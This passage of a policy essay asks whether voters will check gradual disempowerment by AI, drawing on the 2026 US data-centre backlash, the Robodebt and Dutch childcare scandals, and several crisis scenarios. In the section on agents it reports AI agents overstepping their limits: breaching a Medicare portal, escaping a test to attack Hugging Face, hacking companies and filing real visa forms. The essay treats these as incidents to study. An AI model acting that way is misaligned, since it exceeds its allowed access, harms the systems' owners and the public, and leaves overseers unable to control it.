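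Most firms have delegated far less. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of American firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed puts the share at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. The Census Bureau's figure for firms with at least 250 employees was 37 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a supplement to the same survey, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer areas of their business.

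Some of the apparent doubling in the share of firms using AI may come from a change in the survey question. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9 per cent were, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Census Bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about AI used in any business function.

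The Census figures also don't distinguish between a firm that drafts advertisements with AI and one that lets AI decide whom to hire. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 comes a little closer to measuring delegation. When businesses connected their own software to Claude, 77 per cent of uses were automation, in which Claude does a task largely by itself, compared with about 50 per cent on Claude's website, where people type their requests. But these are early adopters' uses of one company's product, and many may involve no important decision.

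None of these figures measures political influence. Claude could do all of Anthropic's research while American politicians feared their voters as much as ever, and voters could lose influence in a country where few firms used AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose some more relevant measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the role of AI in forming policy, and how far voting and other democratic methods still change what governments do.

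## The view that voters already notice and punish harm from AI

Voters might stop gradual disempowerment by objecting to its side effects, even if they don't notice that they are losing influence. A clerk may lose her job to software, or a family's electricity bill may rise because a data centre, which houses the computers that train and run AI models, has opened nearby. They can vote against the politicians they hold responsible, and they can do it now, while governments still need their votes. If enough politicians respond by restricting AI, elections may never stop working.

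On this view, the comparison with chronic hunger fails because AI causes plenty of visible harm. People will notice a redundancy letter or a data centre construction site, whereas a mother may not notice that her child is stunted. The American midterm elections of November 2026 give this argument some support. Data centres had hardly been an issue a year or two earlier, and voters rejected them almost everywhere they appeared on a ballot.

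### The pushback that gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička made the theoretical case in August 2026. He observes that every feedback loop in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh makes things worse. He argues that a realistic scenario would also include negative feedback, which counteracts change. As AI replaced more workers, more of them would organise against it and slow the replacement.

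He describes several ways this might happen. People act on their own interpretation of events, even if it is wrong. If a badly run company lays off staff and everyone blames AI, they will still be angry at AI. So voters may punish someone for a harm without being able to prove who caused it. Workers can also strike, as American screenwriters did in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that people displaced by AI may organise better than earlier workers did, since many of them will be highly skilled. People who feel they are losing a freedom often try to take it back, which psychologists call reactance, so a warning about disempowerment could prevent it by provoking people to resist in time.

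This makes it likely that people would push back, but not that they would push hard enough. Jedlička leaves later researchers to work out when each mechanism would be decisive, and some of the mechanisms would help AI to spread. People who work in the AI industry or are attached to an AI companion might defend AI, and he imagines them forming a bloc of "AI-loyalists". His historical examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Few Luddites could vote, though, so a modern movement might do better.

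He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could reply that this concedes most of what they need, because in their account people who rebelled late would face a government that no longer needed them. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, so it matters a good deal whether voters are already reacting.

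### What voters told pollsters

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. In the same poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

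CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports similar results, with big majorities against a local data centre in every Senate battleground. This probably isn't independent confirmation, because the networks' 2026 figures may well come from the same interviews. According to CBS News, the research company SSRS ran a single voter poll in 2025 for CBS, NBC and four other news organisations.

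AI appears much less important to voters in other polls. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC poll from October in which only 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites another October poll in which the figure was below 1 per cent, and a Gallup poll in which AI and data centres ranked tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

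These results are compatible, because the pollsters asked different questions. In the exit poll, voters rated each issue separately, so the same person could call half a dozen things a major factor. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten said this of government corruption and about as many of the cost of living, so 56 per cent for AI is fairly low. But a question that allows only one answer probably understates concern about AI. A voter who fears that a data centre will raise her electricity bill may well answer "the cost of living".

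Calling something a major factor also doesn't mean it changed anyone's vote. The political scientist Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, notes that about two-thirds of the 56 per cent were Democrats, many of whom would presumably have voted for their party anyway. Most Republicans in the CBS poll also opposed having a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

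### What they did on local ballots

Voters were much harsher on data centres when they could vote on them separately from other issues. Trackers counted between 41 and 47 local measures in ten states. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 and reports that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Harwood has about 800 people and a data centre already in progress, and Trish says that local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would cost the town revenue. Elsewhere the industry lost by an average of 49 percentage points.

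Cato cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules about zoning and approval. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* explains that four of the 21 were proposals by the city of Wilmington to rezone land for data centres, rather than restrictions on them, and that about 80 per cent of voters rejected each one. The 21 measures also weren't all independent, since a statewide coalition helped more than a dozen communities draft theirs, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

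Even so, Ohio's voters may not be unusual. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article for a campaigning news outlet, Slade, Stockton and colleagues calculate that 77 per cent of the 265,967 votes cast on local measures across the country were for restrictions. Almost exactly the same share of voters nationally told NBC they would oppose a data centre near them. Ohio seems to have differed mainly in having organisers who could put a common opinion on the ballot, and Jedlička would expect them to matter.

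Voters in Piqua, a small city in south-western Ohio, punished their officials directly over a data centre. In November 2025 the city's commissioners approved the $1 billion project for Meta in an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. A year later residents voted two to one to ban large data centres and removed three commissioners from office, including the mayor and vice mayor. In WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026), a commissioner who had opposed the project attributed the result to officials having "ignored" and "made fun of" the residents who came to object.

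All five conditions for a punishable harm held in Piqua. Everybody knew who the commissioners were, and they made their decision on a known date, about a site anyone could visit. The remedy was to refuse permission, and the voters were the people who would live beside the building. The remedy may still have come too late, because city officials weren't sure whether the ban would affect Meta's project. WVXU expects that most Ohio projects with permits will go ahead. Nearby Urbana also passed a ban, but a developer was already suing the city over an earlier moratorium, and the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it keeps fighting the lawsuit and loses.

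Many politicians moved to restrict data centres before the election. Ohio already had 125 local bans or pauses (Rogelberg, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, 2026). In July, New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres (Axios, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said the state would stop issuing permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that it was still issuing some, and Abbott lost to a Democrat who called his pause one "in name only". If fear of voters matters more than actual defeats, as Sen's account of famine implies, these early reversals are better evidence of accountability than Abbott's defeat.

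Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that pro-AI political spending groups struggled to turn their money into victories. Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies will use their wealth to weaken voters' control over government, but companies apparently couldn't do that in this election. The election is a poor test of what money can do, though, because it was a landslide and the candidates these groups supported may have been losing for other reasons.

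### AI or Trump?

The Democrats would probably have done well even without data centres as an issue. President Trump's approval was 38 per cent in the early exit polls, on course to be the lowest for any president at a midterm. SSRS had already noticed that disapproval of him closely matched the Democratic vote in two elections for governor in 2025. In New Jersey, 56 per cent of voters disapproved of Trump and the Democrat won 56 per cent of the vote. In Virginia, the figures were 59 and 58 per cent.

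Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety, has made the best attempt to separate the effect of data centres from this general swing. It compared results in 1,540 counties across 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that counties with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further towards the Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states.

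But companies don't choose sites at random. If they prefer fast-growing places near cities, for example, those counties might have moved towards the Democrats anyway. Humans First partly addressed this with a narrower comparison of strongly Republican counties, adjusting for race, population, earlier voting and how rural each county was. Among these, counties with proposed but not yet built data centres moved 1.1 points further towards the Democrats than similar counties without projects. The group says this association doesn't prove that data centres caused the shift.

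Another of its findings suggests that some Republicans stayed at home and few changed sides. In strongly Republican counties with large data centres, the Republican vote fell by an extra 1.1 per cent, while the Democratic vote showed no significant change. The fall in Republican votes can't account for the whole gap. If 70 of every 100 voters in a county would normally choose the Republican and 1.1 per cent of those 70 stay at home, the Republican lead shrinks by only about half a point, whereas the raw gap for such counties was 2.1 points. To produce the rest of the gap, the Democrats would need about 4 per cent more votes than usual. They may have gained those votes, with the estimate too uncertain to count as significant, or the two figures may adjust for different things.

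Two other pieces of evidence conflict with each other. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August poll of 1,000 people, in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic even after the researchers allowed for other differences between voters. But people who already supported the Democrats may have opposed data centres because their party did. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It explains this by saying that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult seats may also have been the most willing to run such advertisements.

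An effect of about one point near data centres could decide a close race but not produce a landslide. A comparison of counties could also miss a wider effect, because if voters everywhere had turned against Republicans over AI, counties without data centres would have shifted against them too.

### A signal or a substitute

Even if voters did punish politicians over data centres, they may not have done so out of concern about human influence. Most of the reasons they gave were local, and many of these voters might have objected just as strongly to a steelworks. In PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, a Washington Post reporter puts environmental concerns such as water and pollution first, and also mentions energy prices. When people in the August poll were asked for their reasons in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 13 per cent mentioned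 distrust of AI. One organiser in Ohio said she didn't oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

Yet the anger may be an early sign of concern about the deeper harm. Nazzaro and Frazin point out that data centres are one of the few tangible forms AI takes, so people who are uneasy about AI may oppose them for lack of other targets. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told them that data centres represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI". He has an interest in believing this, but CBS did find that voters who think AI does more harm than good, who are the majority, opposed a local data centre, while those who expect AI to help society were more open to one.

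State results also suggest a general unease. Cato reports that 55 per cent of voters in Ohio and 53 per cent in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Ohio had the most ballot measures and a Senate race in which data centres were a central issue, so its figure should have been much higher if people cared only about local building and what candidates said about it. But the question combined AI with data centres, so the answers don't separate voters worried about their jobs from those worried about their water.

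Some voters did object to losing influence, but to officials rather than to AI. Piqua's commissioners had cut short the public's chance to stop them. WVXU lists officials' secrecy among the complaints in Ohio, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* says that some of the successful measures require officials to get public approval before a project can proceed. People evidently mind being shut out of a decision when they can see who did it. It is less clear that they would mind if a council slowly came to rely on software for its planning decisions, without anyone in particular shutting them out.

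Alternatively, voters may be directing their anger at data centres as a substitute for the deeper harm, which goes unaddressed. A politician who stops a data centre can claim to have stood up to the AI industry, and voters may feel they've won. Meanwhile, the same government could automate its benefits office. Delhi's emergency measures are at least aimed at the smog, whereas a ban on data centres may do nothing about who makes decisions.

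Companies may also be able to buy off the opposition. After the vote, an industry group announced a voluntary pledge to invest in communities and avoid straining their power and water supplies. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* surveyed more than 3,200 American adults about which investments would win their support. If people drop their objections once a company pays for its own electricity and builds the town a park, they were objecting to the data center itself. It becomes much more plausible that their opposition is a signal about AI if they still object when their bills are falling.

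At present the substitute reading fits the evidence somewhat better, because people mostly gave local reasons and the remedies were mostly local too. That could change. Rajasthan's full grain stores drew attention to a much older hunger, and campaigners there had a remedy ready. Campaigners against data centres don't yet have a similar remedy for the loss of influence. But politicians are clearly thinking about more than data centres, since Cato counts more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions of state legislatures.

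Restrictions on building data centres could also delay disempowerment by accident, if they made computing power scarce enough to slow AI down everywhere. This is plausible because Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, and its next governor has promised a moratorium. However, some analysts expect companies to move their projects to other states, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. The council of an Ohio town that blocks a data centre can still use software that runs on computers in Malaysia.

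## Which AI crises voters could punish, and what a response would fix

AI can cause visible harm in other ways besides data centres. State software can wrongly accuse people, AI agents can break into real systems, many workers can lose their jobs at once, and an essential service can collapse. The first two have already happened, and voters could punish a government over any of the four. But a government could repair all the visible damage without giving people any more influence over AI.

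### Wrongful decisions by the state

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 the tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. It also regarded dual nationality as suspicious. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received. Some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from their families.

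Software was responsible for only part of this. A self-learning program scored applications for risk, and officials then investigated those with high scores. The rule that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small mistake came from legislation and how officials and judges interpreted it.

A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, used internal documents to expose what the tax office was doing, according to Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*. Journalists reported the story, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers about it. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government then promised the families at least €30,000 each, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned.

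Voters didn't punish the prime minister's party in the election that was already due that March. Mark Rutte's VVD came first again and gained a seat, giving it 34 out of 150, according to The Loop's *The Liberal Party once again emerges as the largest party*. Its coalition partner D66 rose from 19 seats to 24. The two MPs best known for pursuing the scandal both saw their parties lose seats. Omtzigt's CDA, which was also in the coalition, fell from 19 to 15, and Leijten's Socialists fell from 14 to 9.

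The pandemic probably explains much of this, because trust in the government had risen strongly since it began, as Electoral Bulletins of the European Union notes. The political scientist Cas Mudde, quoted in C-REX's *The covid-19 vote* (2021), blames the Dutch media. There were also few victims, since even 50,000 parents would have been less than half a per cent of the electorate. In 2023, the VVD lost 10 seats and a new party founded by Omtzigt won 20. Some of that may have been delayed punishment, but immigration was a bigger issue in that election.

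Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, relied on software more directly. The software divided people's yearly income, taken from tax office records, evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The software would have counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported none, and calculated that she owed money. According to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*, the government then issued debt notices without human oversight. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

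Many people saw the problem early. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging. The government still kept using it, and the conservative coalition won the May 2019 election while the scheme was running. The scheme stopped only after the Federal Court ruled against it later that year. Scott Morrison, who had put it forward as social services minister, apologised for it as prime minister in June 2020.

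The Labor opposition promised a royal commission (a powerful public inquiry) and won the 2022 election, though voters had many other reasons to vote against Morrison. The commission reported in 2023 and referred several officials for civil and criminal prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

In both countries the responsible government was obvious, and it could fix the problem simply by stopping the demands and returning the money. But the harm had no clear onset, and each family received its letter separately. A parent whom the tax office told to repay €20,000 could easily think the mistake was her own. Like the starvation deaths in Kalahandi, the cases were too scattered to threaten a government's majority until a court or committee examined them together and gave the public a specific event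 to react to.

The responses were mostly slow attempts to repair the damage. In 2024 many Dutch parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The Australian commission also made recommendations that would restore some human influence. It wanted departments to tell people when software makes a decision, give them a clear way to have it reviewed, and let independent experts examine the rules. It also suggested a public body to audit automated decisions. These recommendations are among the best remedies for any of these crises, but they are easy to neglect once the scandal is over. In December 2025, auditors found that Services Australia, the agency that runs benefits, had still not fully carried out the commission's recommendations on data matching. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls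 Need Work* adds that the agency had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols.

These scandals also came out because lawyers, tribunal members and a few officials could see that something was wrong and say so. If AI systems eventually handle the appeals and the ministry's correspondence as well, fewer people will be able to notice the next scandal.

### AI agents that break into real systems

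Services Australia also runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, got into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending for an internal test. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from another test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

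Documents released to parliament show how slowly news of the Medicare breach reached the Australian government. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

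At a hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to the agency (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Voters can therefore see this kind of harm only if a company decides to disclose it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a worse example. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked about it.

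Australia's government responded quickly, even though the breach hurt few people. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up a taskforce to investigate the breach and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. His government is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents and expects to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Australians were uneasy about AI before they heard about the breach. In an August survey cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

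In the United States, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, on 29 September. They promised four layers of protection:

- technical controls on their models;
- an internal team to check the controls;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee to oversee all of this.

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor appointed by the government.

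In early October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website after a practice version of the form failed to load. A new White House task force then told AI companies they must disclose incidents immediately. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes this as compulsory, but the task force named no penalties. A week later three federal agencies published ten practices for handling such incidents, and these too were voluntary.

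European law requires reports of "serious incidents", and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, although Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the law covers an attack that killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. They also think no escape so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in California's law, or in the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027.

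Democrats will also take over Congress in January, and many have promised hearings on AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties have formed a caucus to assess AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response. There are also several bills, though none had become law by the start of December. One, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would make developers give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a powerful model before release.

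Agent incidents meet the condition about onset, because investigators can date them to the hour, but they do badly on the other conditions. So far the harm has been slight and invisible to most people, and it is easier to tell which company is responsible than which government. Australians can't vote out the American politicians who regulate OpenAI. They could blame their own government for a badly protected website, but that complaint is probably too dull to decide an election.

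Compulsory reporting would restore some human influence, because ministers and voters cannot act on incidents they never hear about. The rest of the response is mostly repair, and some of it depends on more AI. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending over US$500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. At the hearing, Kwon suggested that Australian organisations protect their websites better, which is sensible but treats capable agents as something everyone else has to adapt to.

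### Abrupt job losses

A wave of redundancies would be far easier for voters to notice, but AI has not clearly caused one. The best-known evidence of any effect is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), for which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, they estimated a 13 per cent fall in employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. They found no such fall among older workers in the same jobs. The gap is larger in later updates.

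Other economists doubt that AI caused it. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which would also have hurt young programmers. Researchers at Yale and Brookings found in 2025 that the mix of American jobs was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey on chatbots to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects above about 2 per cent. These results can all be true, because a large loss for a small group of young workers barely moves a national average.

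If AI is reducing junior employment, it seems to be doing so slowly, in a way that voters find hard to punish. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found that American firms adopting AI cut their junior staff mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing them. A graduate who gets no reply to her application has no redundancy letter and doesn't know whether AI was involved.

Voters would be much more likely to respond to job losses from AI if they happened quickly. American employers dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. If AI eliminated a million jobs over a year, monthly dismissals would rise by about 83,000, or 5 per cent, and economists would argue about the increase for years. If it eliminated the same number in one month, dismissals that month would rise by more than half, and the increase would be widely reported.

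Whether voters then punished the government would depend on what they thought had caused the losses. Yotam Margalit compared American counties in the 2004 presidential election and found that voters reacted much more strongly to job losses from foreign competition than to other job losses. This suggests that people punish a government more when they think it could have protected them. He also found that the president lost fewer votes where the government had approved more of the displaced workers for retraining and income support.

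Governments would probably respond to a sudden loss of jobs to AI with income support, because they know how to provide it quickly. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic pushed American unemployment from about 4 to nearly 15 per cent in two months, Congress added US$600 a week to unemployment benefits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for laws on workers' welfare, though they will need the president's agreement.

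Such payments would prevent hunger by restoring what Sen calls people's entitlement to food. But they wouldn't restore the influence people have because employers need them, and Margalit's result suggests that they would also calm voters who might have demanded more. To protect people's influence, a government would have to preserve jobs that AI could do more cheaply, or give people a lasting share in the companies that replaced them. Both are much harder than payments to enact within weeks of a crisis.

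### The failure of an essential service

In one hypothetical crisis, an electricity company has let AI balance its network for ten years, and most of the engineers who once did the job have retired. One January the system fails. The remaining staff can read the instruments but have never run the network themselves, and a region of 3 million people has no power for nine days.

A milder version of this happened without AI in 2015, when a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians. The power companies restored supply within hours, largely because their staff could still go to the substations and operate the equipment by hand. The only difference in the imagined case is that nobody can operate the equipment by hand.

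People could plausibly lose a skill by relying on AI for it. In 2025 a team studying Polish hospitals reported that doctors used to AI assistance during colonoscopies found growths in 22 per cent of patients when working without it, down from 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. Other changes in those hospitals may have contributed to the drop, but the AI had been in use for only a few months.

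A long power cut would meet all five conditions. It would start at a known time and affect nearly every voter in the region, and they would expect the government to have prevented it. The comparison with Ukraine would make the remedy obvious. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that disruption to daily life impresses people more than technical sophistication does. Americans remember the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline because they queued for petrol, although the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls.

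This crisis also has a remedy that would directly restore human influence. A regulator could require the company to keep enough trained staff to run the network by hand, and to have them practise several times a year. But a minister could instead buy a second AI system as a backup, which might be cheaper and even more reliable, as long as the two systems didn't share the same fault. People would then remain just as dependent on AI, but voters who only wanted a reliable power supply would have little reason to prefer the trained staff.

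### Whether a small disaster would help

Many people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", a limited disaster that comes early enough to prompt serious regulation. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked America into spending far more on science. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), thinks it is better for such warnings to come early, because they provide tangible evidence and leave time to use it. The agent incidents of 2026 give this argument some support, since companies and governments did more about rogue agents in the following months than before.

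But people can draw different conclusions from the same disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical terrorist who makes a biological weapon with AI. AI companies could respond that they must quickly build better AI so the world can defend itself.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more formal reason for doubt, using a model of rivals racing to build AI with general abilities. Suppose there are two rivals, winning is worth 100 to either of them, and losing is worth nothing. Whoever wins, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would hurt both equally. A small disaster then persuades them that the harm to each would be 500 rather than 50. Winning and losing both look worse by 45 (10 per cent of the extra 450). Winning is still worth 100 more than losing, so neither rival has a reason to slow down.

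They may even speed up. If each rival puts the risk at 10 per cent when it wins but 20 per cent when the other does, the small disaster raises the advantage of winning from 105 to 150. The exception in the model is a disaster bad enough to make governments change the rewards, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Voters could press their own government to do this, but not a rival country's.

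A quiet period after a warning can also reassure people falsely. Carlsmith expects fewer warning incidents as AI systems become more capable, whether or not they become safer, because more capable systems would be better at avoiding the mistakes that expose them. If Congress passed a law after the Hugging Face attack and several years went by without another incident, voters might reasonably conclude that the law had worked, even if AI systems were no safer.

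The law might also be too narrow. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, because the attack began in a test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

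A broader law has a different danger, because the ability to shut down AI in an emergency gives a government a great deal of power. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Countries declare emergencies when they are already in trouble, so the emergency itself may not be the cause. Still, a shutdown order would return control from AI to a few officials rather than to the public. Parliament could limit the danger by making such powers expire unless it renewed them.

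The most serious objection is that an event large enough to change policy may be too large to recover from. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that a severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing it. By the paper's figures, Covid killed between 15 and 35 million people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. With gradual disempowerment, a crisis might also come after the government has stopped needing its voters.

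Waiting for a disaster is therefore a bad plan, even apart from the people it would hurt. Dan Hendrycks makes a similar point in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he accepts that aviation's safety rules are "written in blood" but wants rules for AI in place before a disaster. The hope for warning shots is partly sensible, because small crises will happen anyway and somebody should have a remedy ready. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working on this.

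### A threshold for human influence

The IPC can turn months of worsening hunger into news by announcing that an area has crossed a threshold. A similar announcement about the loss of human influence might make news without a disaster. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early warning and response system for the most advanced AI, named after the branch of financial regulation that deals with risks to the whole banking system. The hard part of tracking human influence is deciding what to measure.

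Nobody could sensibly give a whole country one score. But the IPC classifies areas, and an auditor could likewise judge one public service at a time, such as disability benefits or the electricity network. These three tests are only an illustration:

- Officials who review the software's decisions catch most of the serious errors.
- Staff can run the service without AI for three days.
- When ministers change a rule, officials can confirm that the decisions have changed accordingly.

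The first test needs some care, because human review can be a formality. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, and officials review 50,000 of them and overturn 100. Either the software is excellent or the officials approve whatever they see. To find out which, auditors could slip 200 deliberately wrong decisions into the pile. If officials catch only 20 of them, they aren't really reviewing the decisions. Airports already test their baggage screeners this way, with fake images of weapons. Robodebt would have failed the first test even without planted errors, because nobody was checking the debt notices.

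A national audit office would be the best body to declare a failure, since it is usually independent of ministers and reports to parliament. A government might avoid declaring one, as the governor of Bengal avoided declaring a famine in 1943. AI companies shouldn't make that decision either, and the auditors would have to do their own checks without relying too heavily on AI.

The public might still ignore an announcement by auditors. People dread famine before any expert declares one, but they don't dread a benefits office failing a test. Governments have published stunting figures for decades without losing office over them, and probably few Australians noticed the 2025 audit of Services Australia. The threshold would probably need a legal consequence. For example, a service that fails might have to stop making automated decisions until it passes. Claimants would then notice the delays,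 and the opposition could ask which minister had let the service fail.

As with the famine threshold, a service that barely passed might seem to be working better than it was. The rule also wouldn't cover influence people lose outside the state, as workers or customers. But it could start with one agency and simple methods, and it would test whether voters care about losing influence when somebody gives them a date and a name.

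The table compares the four crises, assuming that governments respond much as they have to similar events.

| | Wrongful state decisions | Agents breaking into systems | Abrupt job losses | Failed essential service (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear onset | No, until a court or inquiry provides one | Yes | Yes, if the losses are sudden | Yes |
| Visible harm | To each victim, but not to the public at first | Only if the company discloses it | Yes | Yes |
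| Responsible government | Yes | Unclear, especially abroad | Disputed | Yes |
| Known remedy | Yes, stop and refund | Partly | Yes for lost income, not for lost work | Yes, trained staff |
| Victims' votes matter | Weakly | Weakly, with few identifiable victims | Yes | Yes |
| Likely response | Refunds, apologies and an inquiry | Audits, reporting rules and better security | Income support and retraining | Repairs and a backup system |
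| Human influence restored? | Partly, if people gain a real right to review | A little, through compulsory reporting | Mostly not | Only if staff learn to run it by hand |
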